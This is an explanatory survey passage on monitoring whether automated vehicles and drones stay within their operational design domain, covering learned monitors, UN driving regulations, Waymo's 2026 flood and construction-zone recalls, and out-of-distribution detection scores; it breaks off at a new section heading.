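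Torens and colleagues mention that the domain could include time of day and image brightness, but they leave both out, so a drone at 30 metres in near-darkness would pass every test. They also had to map the names in the domain model to the names in the drone's log files by hand. If an engineer mapped "altitude" to height above sea level when the limit meant height above the ground, the monitor would run without errors but check the wrong height.

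Sharp limits cause trouble when sensor readings are noisy. If a drone with a 50-metre limit hovers at that height and its altimeter reading varies by half a metre, the alarm will keep switching on and off. Engineers usually prevent this with two thresholds. The alarm might start above 50 metres and stop only below 48, which means the drone loses a little of its permitted range after each alarm.

The monitor checked recorded logs for violations, including logs from real flights of the drone and from simulated flights of an aircraft that detects other aircraft. The team intends to use the monitor during flight later. The test is evidence that the specification was translated correctly into a monitor, but checking old logs cannot show whether a pilot or an autopilot would have had time to respond.

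### Learning the boundary in simulation

Rule checks work only if someone knows the limits. This is often unrealistic for a learned component, especially since, as *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* (2024) notes, the vehicle's manufacturer may have bought the component from a supplier. The manufacturer can still run the whole system in a simulator, record when it gets into trouble, and train a monitor to recognize the conditions that precede the trouble.

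Torfah and colleagues explain the procedure with TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network that estimates from camera images how far an aircraft is from the centreline of a runway. A controller uses this estimate to steer the aircraft along the runway. One possible safety requirement is that the aircraft not be more than 2.5 metres off the centreline for more than 10 time steps. The researchers had no information about the images Boeing used to train the network.

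First, a program describes the possible conditions. In the runway example, the time varies between 6 am and 6 pm, it rains in a third of the runs, and the aircraft starts up to 8 metres to either side of the centreline and up to 30 degrees off course. The simulator runs many such cases, and other software records whether each run meets the requirement.

The next step is to discard any data in the records that a real aircraft's instruments could not reliably supply. The software then cuts each run into short windows and labels each window by whether the aircraft breaks the requirement within a set time afterwards, called the prediction horizon. Suppose the monitor looks back 5 seconds and ahead 10 seconds, and the aircraft breaks the requirement at second 60. The window ending at second 45 is labelled "safe" because its prediction horizon ends at second 55. The window ending at second 52 is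 labelled "unsafe", although the aircraft may still be close to the centreline. A learning algorithm trained on these labels can therefore learn to recognize signs of a violation before it happens.

The labels can use facts that the monitor never receives. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023), a survey of such methods, notes that the safety requirement may refer to events the tested system cannot observe. For example, the simulator has the aircraft's true distance from the centreline even when TaxiNet's estimate is badly wrong.

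Two windows can also contain identical observations but have different labels. For example, they may both show rain at 4 pm, but one runway has long skid marks that no instrument records. Torfah and colleagues add a step to resolve such conflicts before training. If engineers label both windows "unsafe", the monitor will raise false alarms on clean runways, and if they label both "safe", it will miss exits on marked ones. Avoiding both errors requires another instrument that can detect the marks.

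This approach changes what the domain is. Cluitmans (2025), in *Learning Predictive Monitors for Autonomous Vehicles Using Binary Decision Trees*, restates the definition from Torfah's work. Let $\sigma$ be the observations so far, $d$ the prediction horizon and $D$ the domain. Then, in words,

$$\sigma \in D \iff \text{every run that produces } \sigma \text{ stays safe for another } d \text{ steps}.$$

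Under this definition, the domain depends on the vehicle's sensors. If a vehicle can't distinguish a wet road from an icy one, and it would crash on the ice, the wet road is outside the domain too. Nobody knows $D$ exactly, so the monitor approximates it.

In a bachelor's thesis, Cluitmans tested a variation of the method in three simulated driving scenes, each with one moving car and one parked car. The monitor was a decision tree, which classifies observations through a series of yes-or-no questions. The moving car braked whenever the monitor raised an alarm. Cluitmans measured how often the runs ended in a violation, how often the alarm went off, and how often it went off too late. Late alarms matter because a monitor may correctly predict a collision that the car no longer has room to avoid.

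In simple scenes the decision trees worked well, with very few violations and a stable rate of alarms. In more complex scenes they overfitted, picking up accidental details of the training runs, and raised alarms far more often than violations occurred. Some of those alarms may have prevented a collision, but this is hard to tell once the car has braked. Even the hardest scene had only two cars, so the result is discouraging for the use of small decision trees in a city.

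A false-alarm rate that looks low for a single check can produce too many alarms over a whole journey. A monitor that checks twice a second makes 7,200 decisions an hour. If one in a thousand safe checks wrongly raises an alarm, the driver gets about seven false alarms an hour, or fewer separate ones if the errors come in bursts. Cluitmans argues that a monitor should err on the side of false alarms because a missed exit can kill someone. This is right for a single decision, but drivers who hear seven false alarms an hour will probably ignore them or stop using the feature.

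### Narrowing the domain when a sensor fails

Both of these designs treat the vehicle itself as constant. But radars fail and lenses get dirty, and a vehicle with a failed radar may be safe in fewer conditions. Colwell and colleagues proposed in 2018 that the vehicle should then switch to a smaller domain, which they call a restricted operational domain. *Supporting Safe Decision Making Through Holistic System-Level Representations & Monitoring* (Nolte, Jatzkowski and colleagues, 2020) describes the design. Health monitors check the components and send their results to a manager, software that determines which restrictions now apply. A separate monitor checks whether the vehicle is operating within them and sends the result to a supervisor, which selects a mode of operation such as an emergency manoeuvre.

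Suppose a car's full domain allows 130 km/h in fog with a visibility of 300 metres, because its radar detects vehicles that the cameras cannot see. The radar fails on a clear day while the car is doing 110 km/h. The manager then adds a minimum visibility of 1,000 metres and a maximum speed of 90 km/h to the specification. The visibility is sufficient but the speed is too high, so the car slows down and continues. If it later drives into fog, it leaves the restricted domain, although the same conditions would have been well inside the full one.

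Exit detection and fault detection usually run separately, but this design connects them. A car with a minor fault can then finish its journey, where a simpler system would have to stop. However, engineers must determine in advance what each fault implies, and faults can interact. A car may cope without its radar or without one of its cameras, but not without both. Ten sensors that can each be working, degraded or failed have 59,049 possible combinations of states. The method also can't help when a health monitor misses a fault, as might happen with a thin film of dirt on a lens.

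Nolte and colleagues criticize Colwell's team for leaving to future work the important question of how the driving software should use monitoring results. They think a vehicle should adapt its plans to its remaining abilities, for instance by not overtaking. Such planning can take seconds, and a critical error requires a much faster reaction, so they suggest that the vehicle may also need a separate backup system. Among the more recent proposals they review, only one other lets monitoring results influence the driving. Its brief simulated example controlled only the car's forward movement.

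### Foreseeing an exit

A correct alarm at the moment of exit is too late for a car that has to hand over to a person. The distance it covers in the meantime is its speed multiplied by the handover time. At 130 km/h, which is 36.1 metres per second, a ten-second handover takes

$$36.1 \text{ m/s} \times 10 \text{ s} \approx 361 \text{ m}.$$

The monitor must therefore foresee the exit at least 361 metres ahead. This assumes that it reacts to the first sign of trouble and that the driver responds. If it waits three seconds to confirm a reading, and the car has to brake to a standstill at a gentle 3 m/s² because nobody has taken over, the distance becomes

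$$s = v\,(t_{\text{confirm}} + t_{\text{handover}}) + \frac{v^2}{2a} \approx 469 + 217 = 686 \text{ m}.$$

At 60 km/h the same sum comes to about 263 metres. Slowing down at the first sign of an exit is therefore useful even before the monitor has confirmed it, because it shortens the distance over which the monitor's assessment has to be correct.

Whether a vehicle can recognize a condition 361 metres ahead depends on the condition. The end of a motorway is easy, because the distance is on the map. Roadworks have to be recognizable at that range, and they won't be if they are just around a bend or visibility is 200 metres. In such cases the manufacturer can lower the permitted speed, find another source of information, or accept that some exits will come without enough warning.

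Conditions that change gradually, such as rain, allow a statistical forecast. Ríos Insua, Caballero and Naveiro (2021), in *Managing driving modes in automated driving systems*, collect the domain's variables into a list $G_t$ that covers the road environment, the behaviour of the driving system, and the state of the vehicle, such as its tyre pressure. From the data $D_t$ available at time $t$, they calculate the probability that the vehicle will be outside its domain $\mathcal{G}$ after $k$ more time steps:

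$$q = \Pr(G_{t+k} \notin \mathcal{G} \mid D_t).$$

If $q$ exceeds a high threshold, the system issues a critical warning that the vehicle is about to leave its domain. If $q$ exceeds only a lower threshold, the driver gets a standard warning that the limit is approaching. The system also issues a warning when a new reading was very unlikely under the forecast. Only the critical warning about the domain leads the system to assess whether to give up control.

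The forecast needs a model of how conditions change. One of their examples treats each measurement as a true level plus noise, and lets the level drift at random:

$$G_t = F_t + V_t, \qquad F_t = F_{t-1} + W_t .$$

Here $F_t$ is the true level, $V_t$ the measurement noise and $W_t$ the drift in one step. Suppose the limit is 10 mm/h of rain, the current estimate of the level is uncertain by 0.5 mm/h, the measurement noise is also 0.5, and the drift is 0.3 per step (all as standard deviations). Ten steps ahead, the forecast has a standard deviation of

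$$\sqrt{0.5^2 + 10 \times 0.3^2 + 0.5^2} \approx 1.18 \text{ mm/h}.$$

If the estimated rainfall is now 7 mm/h, the probability of a reading above the limit is about 0.6%. At 9 mm/h it is 20%, and at 9.8 mm/h it is 43%. With thresholds of 15% and 40%, the monitor would give no warning at 7 mm/h, a standard warning at 9 mm/h and a critical warning at 9.8 mm/h.

Ríos Insua and colleagues give ten half-second steps as a typical planning horizon, and say that it should cover at least the driver's reaction time plus a buffer. At 130 km/h, a vehicle travels only 181 metres in those five seconds, half the distance needed for a ten-second handover. Doubling the horizon increases the uncertainty, so the probability at 7 mm/h rises from 0.6% to 2.4%. A monitor that forecasts further ahead must either warn more often or use higher thresholds and miss more exits. The drift model also does not account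 for trends, so it gives the same forecast for steady rain at 9 mm/h as for rain that has risen from 3 to 9 mm/h in the last minute.

The researchers tested the scheme in a very simple simulation of a single-lane road divided into cells, some containing rocks or puddles. The car could sense a rock three cells ahead but a puddle only one cell ahead, so it had to estimate the chance of puddles further on. In 1,000 simulated trips of 1,000 cells each, every crash happened while a distracted driver was in control. The researchers attribute these crashes to human error, but the automated system had asked the driver to take over.

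In a second experiment, Ríos Insua and colleagues raised the alarm threshold for puddles from 25% to 30% and for rocks from 15% to 25%. They also lowered the probability of driver distraction above which the system takes back control, from 75% to 50%. Crashes and skids fell substantially because the driver spent less time in control. A false alarm therefore reduces safety as well as comfort if it hands the car to someone who isn't paying attention. They leave optimizing the thresholds, the best values of which depend on the driver, to future research.

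### Revising the boundary, and attaching a confidence to it

Manufacturers update the learned parts of their vehicles, and each update may change where the vehicle can safely drive. Salvi, Weiß and Trapp (2024), in *Online Identification of Operational Design Domains of Automated Driving System Features*, propose identifying a driving feature's domain from data and revising it once the feature is in use. To judge whether the feature meets its requirements, their method uses a "fuzzy" test, which generally means one that allows degrees between pass and fail. It then helps engineers generate conditional statements that people can read. In a case study of a lane-change assistant, they report a 55% improvement in scalability, which allows the feature to operate in a broader domain. To know whether the broader domain is safe, a manufacturer would also need the rate of missed exits within the added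 conditions.

Other methods estimate how well a component is likely to perform instead of giving a yes-or-no answer. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) does this for the object detector of a car that parks itself. The method works backwards from a hazard, such as hitting a pedestrian, to the events that could cause it and then to measurable conditions such as light, fog, rain and speed. A Bayesian network, which is a graph of variables linked by probabilities, combines these conditions with uncertainties about the data and the model. During driving, the network takes in current measurements and returns the expected performance and a variance. The variance is useful because a condition with few tests may deserve more caution than a thoroughly tested one with the same expected performance.

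Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance also refine the boundaries by training a decision tree on simulation records. Engineers should read the rules such a method produces, because they can contradict each other, as two of the printed examples do. When the light, fog and sun angle are within certain limits, one rule places every car faster than 43.79 km/h outside the domain. Another places cars faster than 56.64 km/h inside it, as long as the rain isn't too heavy. Within those limits, a car doing 60 km/h on a dry day is therefore both inside and outside the domain. The two researchers also express the domain in formal logic, which would allow software to find such contradictions.

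Sun's University of Waterloo dissertation, *Operational Design Domain Monitoring and Augmentation for Autonomous Driving*, also uses knowledge gained before deployment. Tests under known conditions give a probability of failure for each condition, and the monitor starts from these probabilities when it assesses risk on the road. This can make its warnings more accurate, as long as conditions on the road resemble those in the tests.

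### From the simulator to the road

Apart from the drone logs, the experimental evidence for these monitors comes largely from simulators, where conditions are much easier to observe. In the TaxiNet example, the program that creates the scene sets the amount of rain, so the exact value is known. A real aircraft has to estimate it, and a monitor that is accurate with the true value will be less accurate with the estimate. Engineers can add errors to the simulated readings, but they need to know what kinds of errors the real instruments make.

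Road trials avoid this problem but take a long time, because exits are rare. By the same arithmetic as for an agent's trial tasks, a manufacturer would need 299 exits without a miss to be 95% confident that its monitor catches more than 99% of them. If test cars met unmapped roadworks once every 1,000 km, they would have to drive about 300,000 km to collect that many, and farther if the monitor missed one. Someone would also have to establish independently when each exit happened, because the monitor doesn't record the exits it misses.

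A cheaper method is to record ordinary drives, have people mark the exits, and run the monitor on the recordings, much as Torens and colleagues did with their flights. Engineers can repeat the test on the recordings for every new version of the software without putting anyone at risk. They can measure how many metres before each exit the warning would have come, but they need people in cars or driving simulators to find out whether the person in the driving seat would have taken over in that distance.

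## What a vehicle does on exit, and how this failed in 2026

When a level 3 car detects that it is about to leave its domain, it must alert the driver, keep driving while the driver gets ready, and stop by itself if nobody takes over. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets numerical requirements for this in cars that drive themselves along a motorway lane. The regulation has been in force since January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations treaty record (2020). It originally limited these systems to 60 km/h, and amendments of January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h.

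### Handing over to the driver

Under Regulation 157, the request to take over is called a transition demand, and its timing depends on whether the car can know about the event in advance. A planned event is known in advance, such as the motorway exit on the driver's route. The car must issue the demand early enough to stop before the event if the driver never responds. An unplanned event is likely to happen, but the car cannot know about it in advance. The regulation's examples include roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings, an approaching emergency vehicle and a load falling from a lorry. The car must issue the demand as soon as it detects such an event.

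The system must also demand that the driver take over when a component it needs fails, or when any condition for switching it on is no longer met. Some of those conditions concern the driver, so leaving the seat for more than a second or unfastening the belt will trigger a demand even on a clear road.

The demand starts with a visual signal and a sound or vibration, and the car shuts down any entertainment the driver was using on its screens. Within four seconds the warning must become more insistent. The car keeps driving throughout and may slow down, but it should not stop unless the situation forces it to, such as when something blocks the road. If the driver still has not taken over, the car begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, which brings it to a standstill.

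The manoeuvre may start "earliest 10 s after the start of the transition demand". This is a minimum wait to protect the driver, not a deadline for the car to act. The car may begin sooner only if it or its driving system has a severe failure.

Under the regulation, the manoeuvre should brake no harder than 4 m/s² in normal circumstances. At 130 km/h, stopping at that rate takes about 163 metres, in addition to the 361 metres the car covers during the ten-second wait. If the car holds its speed during the wait, the demand for a planned event therefore has to come at least 524 metres before the event. At 60 km/h, the distance is about 201 metres.

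No such distance exists for an unplanned event. The driver is guaranteed ten seconds before the car begins its manoeuvre, but a car travelling at 130 km/h that first detects roadworks from 200 metres away will reach them in five and a half seconds. The system then has to deal with the roadworks itself. The regulation therefore requires it to be able to stop behind a blocked lane from any speed at which it operates, and ties its maximum speed to how far ahead it can detect objects.

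When the car does stop, the regulation requires it to choose the place that most reduces risk given the circumstances, including traffic, weather and system failures. That place could be the hard shoulder, or the car's own lane if it can't get any further. A system may drive faster than 60 km/h only if it can change lanes during the manoeuvre. Once stopped, the car stays there with its hazard lights on until a person moves it.

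All of this depends on another requirement, that the system recognize every situation in which it has to hand over. The manufacturer declares the types of situation. A track test can show whether the driver gets ten seconds, but it can only sample the situations the system is supposed to recognize.

### Rules for vehicles with no driver

A robotaxi has nobody to hand over to, because its passenger may be a child or unable to drive. In June 2026 a United Nations forum approved two sets of rules that cover such vehicles. UN Regulation 185 is for countries in a 1958 agreement on vehicle approval, and Global Technical Regulation 26 (GTR 26) is for the parties to a separate agreement, including the United States and China. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, manufacturers must run an audited safety management system, show that their test methods are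 credible, and monitor their vehicles after deployment. The vehicles must drive at least as well as a competent human.

The forum's working groups have also been settling how to describe the domain and exit from it. A revision of the official guidance, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, defines the domain much as SAE International does and replaces "violation" with "failure to meet the ODD conditions". The new phrase is better because a vehicle caught in a sudden hailstorm can leave its domain without anyone breaking a rule.

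A vehicle that cannot continue is supposed to fall back to a "mitigated risk condition". According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), drafters replaced "minimal risk manoeuvre" with this phrase in one table of Regulation 185 in May 2026. Taken literally, the new term sets a weaker standard, because a risk can be mitigated without being made as low as possible.

A British paper of September 2026, summarized by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), lists open questions about how to define a mitigated risk condition, how to assess the risk, and whether the driving feature should switch off afterwards. It includes ODD exits among the reasons a vehicle may end up in this condition, along with collisions, faults, remote commands to stop, and drivers who fail to take over. In October, four countries and the European Transport Safety Council proposed that a vehicle should go directly to this condition when too little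 time remains for a handover. Their rule would cover a car that detects roadworks from 200 metres away.

Regulation 185 is still a draft in late November 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of it on 30 July and gave them six months to object. If no more than a fifth of the parties object, the regulation will count as adopted and enter into force on the same day at the end of January 2027. UN News had expected the new rules to come into force about a month after the vote.

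### Flood water and closed lanes

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, runs driverless cars in several American cities. In 2026 it had to explain to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, why its cars had driven into places they should have stayed out of. Its recall reports are the company's own accounts, but they include causes and dates that press coverage often lacks.

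On 20 April, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, and drove on. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo says that on faster roads its cars "may slow but not stop" when they detect such water. The recall for this defect covered 3,791 vehicles.

The second recall concerned roadworks on freeways. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists one event on 11 April and five on 19 April in which cars in Phoenix failed to recognize ramp-closure signs, drove past them and entered planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had operational measures in place to improve its cars' awareness of closures.

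On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into adjacent freeway lanes that were closed for ongoing construction. Waymo says the system gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognize the construction zone. The company restricted freeway driving again on 19 May and in June decided on another recall, of 3,871 vehicles.

The updated software recognizes construction zones better, gives them more weight against other hazards, and slows the car when it detects that the car may be in one. Waymo also arranged for remote staff to give more help to cars that had entered a zone. The company began returning to freeways on 25 June, and by 29 June every driverless vehicle had the new software.

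### Unseen, outweighed, or answered too weakly

The Phoenix cars failed at observation. Their software did not recognize the signs that were there, so it gave later parts of the system nothing to react to. Better cameras or better-trained recognition could correct this, but so could a list of the closures. Since the closures were planned, somebody had such a list, and a car with it would not have needed to read the signs.

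At least some of the Bay Area cars may have recognized the construction zone and driven into it anyway. Suppose, for example, that a car's planner adds up the penalties for the risks on each possible path and takes the path with the lowest total. A lorry has stopped in the car's lane, and staying behind it has a penalty of 50 because traffic is approaching from the rear. Driving through the cones has a penalty of 30, so the car enters the closed lane. If the engineers had set the penalty for closed lanes at 80, the car would have stayed behind the lorry.

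Under a written specification of the kind Shakeri proposes, the vehicle is outside its domain if any one statement is false, but in this planner a false statement only adds a penalty to a path, which a large enough danger elsewhere can outweigh. Even a monitor that reported the construction zone perfectly would not have helped unless the planner was required to act on the report.

An absolute ban on closed lanes would protect the workers better, but it would also stop a car from swerving into an empty closed lane to avoid a lorry sliding towards it. Regulation 157 deals with a similar problem by letting a car swerve across a lane marking only when a collision is imminent, meaning that braking at less than 5 m/s² could not prevent it. Swerving must also be at least as safe for everyone as braking. Engineers could treat cones the same way, allowing a car through them only in an emergency and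 not to get past slow traffic.

In the flood, the car detected the danger but only slowed down, and Waymo issued its flood recall because this was not enough. Slowing down helps in a construction zone, where a car at half the speed has a quarter of the kinetic energy and workers have more time to get out of the way, so Waymo's remedy for roadworks includes it. It helps much less at the edge of deep water, because a car that enters slowly still ends up in the water.

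Engineers can distinguish these faults, which look the same to a bystander, by checking the car's records. If the construction zone does not appear in the perception software's output, the car failed to detect it. If the zone appears there but the chosen path runs through it, the fault lies in how the planner handled it. The engineers then have to judge whether the planner ignored the zone or reacted insufficiently, which can be a matter of degree. Waymo's "and/or" leaves the question open for the seven Bay Area cars, and its remedy addresses both possibilities.

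The distinction matters because fixing one fault can leave the others in place. After what happened in Phoenix, Waymo gave its cars better information about closed roads. A month later, its cars in another state entered closed lanes, this time by driving between the cones.

The number of cars involved also helps identify the cause. Human drivers who miss a sign usually do so independently, but Waymo's cars run the same software. When five of them pass ramp closures on one day, or seven enter closed lanes on another, the most likely explanation is that they share a weakness. This matters for testing because the earlier figure of 299 trials without a failure assumes that the trials are independent. If 299 cars drive past the same well-lit sign, they have tested only one situation.

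### Changing where and when the cars may drive

Neither recall report mentions an operational design domain, though Waymo refers to its system's "approved scope of operation" in the flood report. Treating the April and May events as ODD exits is therefore an interpretation.

For the flood, it is at least as plausible that the car met a hard situation inside its domain and handled it badly. Waymo's first remedy was to exclude "additional operating conditions" with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads, which would put a car in the same place and weather outside the domain. Those conditions must therefore have been within the approved scope on the morning of 20 April. One could also argue that no engineer designed the system to drive through deep water, so the car left its domain at the water's edge whatever the approved scope was. The car needs to drive better if the flood was inside its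 domain, but it needs to recognize the exit and stop if the flood was outside.

Waymo could change the scope much faster than it could change the driving. It applied the restriction to all the affected vehicles on the day of the flood, through "weather-related operational controls" and changes to its maps. A weather control needs a forecast or a rain report, a list of roads where water collects, and a threshold at which the fleet's software stops sending cars there. A map change can remove a road altogether. In both cases, people and software overseeing the whole fleet make the decision, so no individual car has to recognize a flood.

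This replaces a condition that is hard to observe with one that is easier, like using a thermometer to keep a vehicle away from black ice. It will exclude many roads that are actually dry, but these false alarms do fairly little harm in a fleet because a car can take another route. Missed exits are the bigger problem, since rain can fall harder than forecast and a blocked drain can flood a street that is not on any list.

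The restriction did not prevent every such event. After the recall, another car drove into a flooded street in Atlanta, and Waymo had to pause its service there (Engadget, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026). According to the report filed in May, the permanent remedy was still in development. NHTSA (2026) acknowledged the restriction as an interim remedy and told Waymo to submit an amended report describing the final one.

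### The freeway order of November

The software fix for roadworks lasted about four months. SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up* (2026) reports that a Waymo car drove into a construction zone on 5 November. The next day, another tried to overtake California Highway Patrol officers who were running a traffic break, in which police hold back the traffic behind them. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) counted three cars that entered a closed construction area on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* describes this as one incident, while Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* says the cars entered on separate occasions. If they did, the same weakness probably persisted from one entry to the next.

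On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". The order applies to Waymo's permits for both carrying passengers and testing without a driver, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). The DMV noted that the November incidents came after Waymo's corrective actions for similar incidents in May. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets, but it continues to test on freeways with trained staff behind the wheel.

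In the terms used for agents, California moved the permission boundary because it no longer trusted the company's account of the competence boundary. The order is also easy for a car to follow, because a map is enough to keep it off freeways. A rule against entering construction zones would require the car to recognize them, which is what had gone wrong. However, the order also prevents freeway trips that would have met no roadworks.

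The order stays in force until Waymo shows the DMV that its corrections work, including that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. The cars were still off the freeways on 23 November. By then, Engadget reports, Waymo had filed two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for intersections where a person directs traffic. It had already sent out an update for the intersections, after a collision involving an officer directing traffic, but was still working on a remedy for the closed lanes.

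A car that tries to pass a traffic break may have misclassified the patrol car as an ordinary slow vehicle, or it may have recognized the patrol car but given it too little weight. The DMV's conditions require the company to show that its cars can both detect these situations and respond to them, so fixing only one of these faults would not be enough.

### When stopping is the hazard

In April the danger came from a car that didn't stop for water, but in November cars that did stop caused trouble in San Francisco. A storm on 18 November brought 58.7 mm of rain to the city centre, the most for that date since 1918, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026). Waymo had been watching the storm for hours and had already reduced the number of cars on the road when it suspended its whole Bay Area service shortly after 11 a.m.

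By then some of its cars were standing in the water. One stopped at Oak and Cole Streets in the least flooded lane, which other drivers needed. Another blocked part of Bayshore Boulevard. The mayor counted at least five stalled cars. Engadget describes one that stopped in the middle of a flooded crosswalk, forcing other cars to drive around it, and another that sat in the road and told its passenger to stay inside.

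Each of these cars had reached a stable, stopped state, but it is less clear whether stopping reduced the risk. A stationary car in a flooded lane can't be swept away at speed, but water may rise around the passenger, another driver may hit the car, and an ambulance may have to find another street. The risk also depends on how many cars stop, because a fleet whose cars all respond to a storm in the same way can block many lanes at once. In December 2025, a power cut had already left Waymo's cars blocking intersections across the city.

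Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who writes about automated driving, had criticized the J3016 definition that allows such stops to count as a success. In an essay for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society, he objects that the definition makes the minimal risk condition depend on what the particular automated driving system can do. If a system can only stop in its own lane, then doing so is its minimal risk condition, and it always succeeds. By the same reasoning, any level 3 system that stops when its driver fails to respond would qualify as level 4, and the difference between the levels would disappear.

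Smith proposes separating two conditions. The attainable one is the best that this system can do, given its own limits, the state of the rest of the vehicle, and the surroundings. The expected one leaves out the limits of the driving system. If $S(V,E)$ is the set of stops that the vehicle $V$ and the environment $E$ allow, $S(A,V,E)$ is the smaller set that the driving system $A$ can also reach, and $r(s)$ is the risk of a stop $s$, his proposal comes to roughly this:

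$$r_{\text{expected}} = \min_{s \in S(V,E)} r(s), \qquad r_{\text{attainable}} = \min_{s \in S(A,V,E)} r(s) \ge r_{\text{expected}} .$$

When the attainable risk is higher than the expected risk, the driving system has failed, even if it did the best it could.

Smith's expected condition requires, at minimum, that the vehicle stop outside an active traffic lane unless the vehicle itself or the surroundings make this impossible. In one of his examples, a driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic. No driver could get the car to the shoulder, so stopping in the lane meets the expectation. The same holds if a blizzard makes a narrow road impassable for everyone. But if a collision with a deer destroys the sensors, the car could still roll to the shoulder, and only the driving system's inability to sense the road prevents it. Smith counts stopping in the lane as a failure in this case, even though it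 may be the best available choice.

By this standard, some of the storm stops were probably failures. Infobae reports that one passenger, Amy Gutiérrez, was in a car that stopped at the flooded corner of Fell Street and Masonic Avenue. After half an hour of failed attempts, Waymo's staff moved the car remotely into the right-hand lane, so it could still move and reach a less obstructive place. The water may have been deeper when the car first stopped, and then even a good human driver might have stayed put. The crosswalk stop is a clearer case if the cars that drove around the Waymo went through the same water, because that would mean the street was passable.

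Regulation 157 is closer to the definition that Smith criticizes. It requires the greatest reduction of risk achievable under the circumstances, which include system failures, so a car that has lost its sensors can comply by stopping in its lane. Requiring the ability to change lanes above 60 km/h partly addresses this problem, because it rules out systems that could never have reached the shoulder. The term "mitigated risk condition" doesn't address it further, because almost any stop reduces some risk.

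Smith concedes that his proposal needs to distinguish the driving system from the rest of the vehicle, which is hard to do. A brake actuator might belong to either, particularly in a vehicle designed for automation from the start. J3016 already relies on this distinction when it attributes some emergency stops to the vehicle and others to the ADS. His proposal also needs someone to judge what a car could have done on a flooded street, which is difficult after the water has gone. Even so, investigators could use it to examine why a car stopped where it did, while the existing definition covers only whether it stopped.

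An operator can also prevent bad stops by taking cars off the road before they would need to stop. Waymo brought its cars back the day after the storm, then suspended the Bay Area service again at 4 a.m. on 23 November, ahead of more heavy rain and flooding that forecasters expected. The company's stated reason was to "keep transit corridors clear for first responders" and other essential services (Los Angeles Times, *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms*, 2026). Cars in the depot cannot block Oak Street and don't have to judge the depth of floodwater. However, the pause also removed service from streets that stayed dry during the week of Thanksgiving, and Waymo did not specify how long it would last.

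## Detecting inputs unlike the training data

The monitors described so far check only listed conditions, so they can't react to a condition that nobody thought of. Machine-learning researchers have tried to do without the list by building detectors that compare each new input with the model's training data and raise an alarm when the two look too different. Researchers call such an input out-of-distribution. Many titles in the field shorten this to OOD, which is easy to confuse with ODD.

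A detector consists of a score and a threshold. If $s(x)$ measures how unfamiliar the input $x$ is, then

$$\text{alarm} \iff s(x) \ge \lambda .$$

*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) states the rule in this form for image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed list of categories. Most of the research has been on these classifiers. A picture of a car is out-of-distribution for an animal classifier because no correctly labeled picture of a car could appear in its training data.

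### Three scores

The last layer of a classifier produces one number for each category, called a logit. The softmax function converts the logits $f_1, \dots, f_K$ into positive numbers that add up to 1, which people usually read as probabilities. In 2017 Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed using the largest of them as a score:

$$\text{MSP}(x) = \max_k \frac{e^{f_k}}{\sum_{c} e^{f_c}} .$$

The maximum softmax probability is the probability a classifier assigns to its most likely class. A low value suggests an unfamiliar input, so a detector raises an alarm when the value falls below a threshold.

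The energy score, which Liu and colleagues proposed in 2020, uses the same logits:

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_{c} e^{f_c} .$$

Here a high value suggests an unfamiliar input. Some papers leave out the minus sign, which reverses the direction.

Suppose a classifier for cats, dogs and horses gives one picture the logits (4, 1, 0). The top probability is $e^4/(e^4+e^1+e^0) = 54.6/58.3$, or about 0.94. A second picture gets (1, −2, −3), with each logit 3 lower. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so the top probability is again 0.94. The energy, $-\ln\sum_i e^{z_i}$ for logits $z_i$, is about −4.07 for the first picture and −1.07 for the second. Accepting only pictures with energy below −2 therefore keeps the first and rejects the second, while no threshold on the softmax probability can separate them.

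The second picture may have given the network little evidence of any animal, but more of a cat than of a dog or a horse. That reading assumes that familiar pictures get larger logits. The usual training procedure doesn't ensure this, because it scores only the network's probabilities, which stay the same when all the logits rise or fall by the same amount. Familiar pictures often get larger logits in practice, but engineers have to check this for each network.

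Lee and colleagues proposed a third score in 2018, which looks inside the network. Let $z(x)$ be the list of numbers, called features, that an inner layer computes for the input. Engineers calculate the average features $\mu_c$ of the training examples in each category, and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that describes how the features vary around those averages. The score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest category:

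$$M(x) = \min_c \,(z(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(z(x)-\mu_c).$$

The squared Mahalanobis distance measures how far off an input is relative to normal variation. If two independent features have standard deviations of 1 and 10, an input that is 5 units off on only the first scores 25. An input that is 5 units off on only the second scores 0.25. The same expression determines the shape of the bumps in the method of Christensen and colleagues.

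This score can flag an input even when the network gives a high-confidence output, but it can only detect differences that the features retain. A network that has learned to ignore backgrounds may produce nearly the same features for a dog on a lawn and a dog on the Moon.

### How good a detector is, and how often its alarms are right

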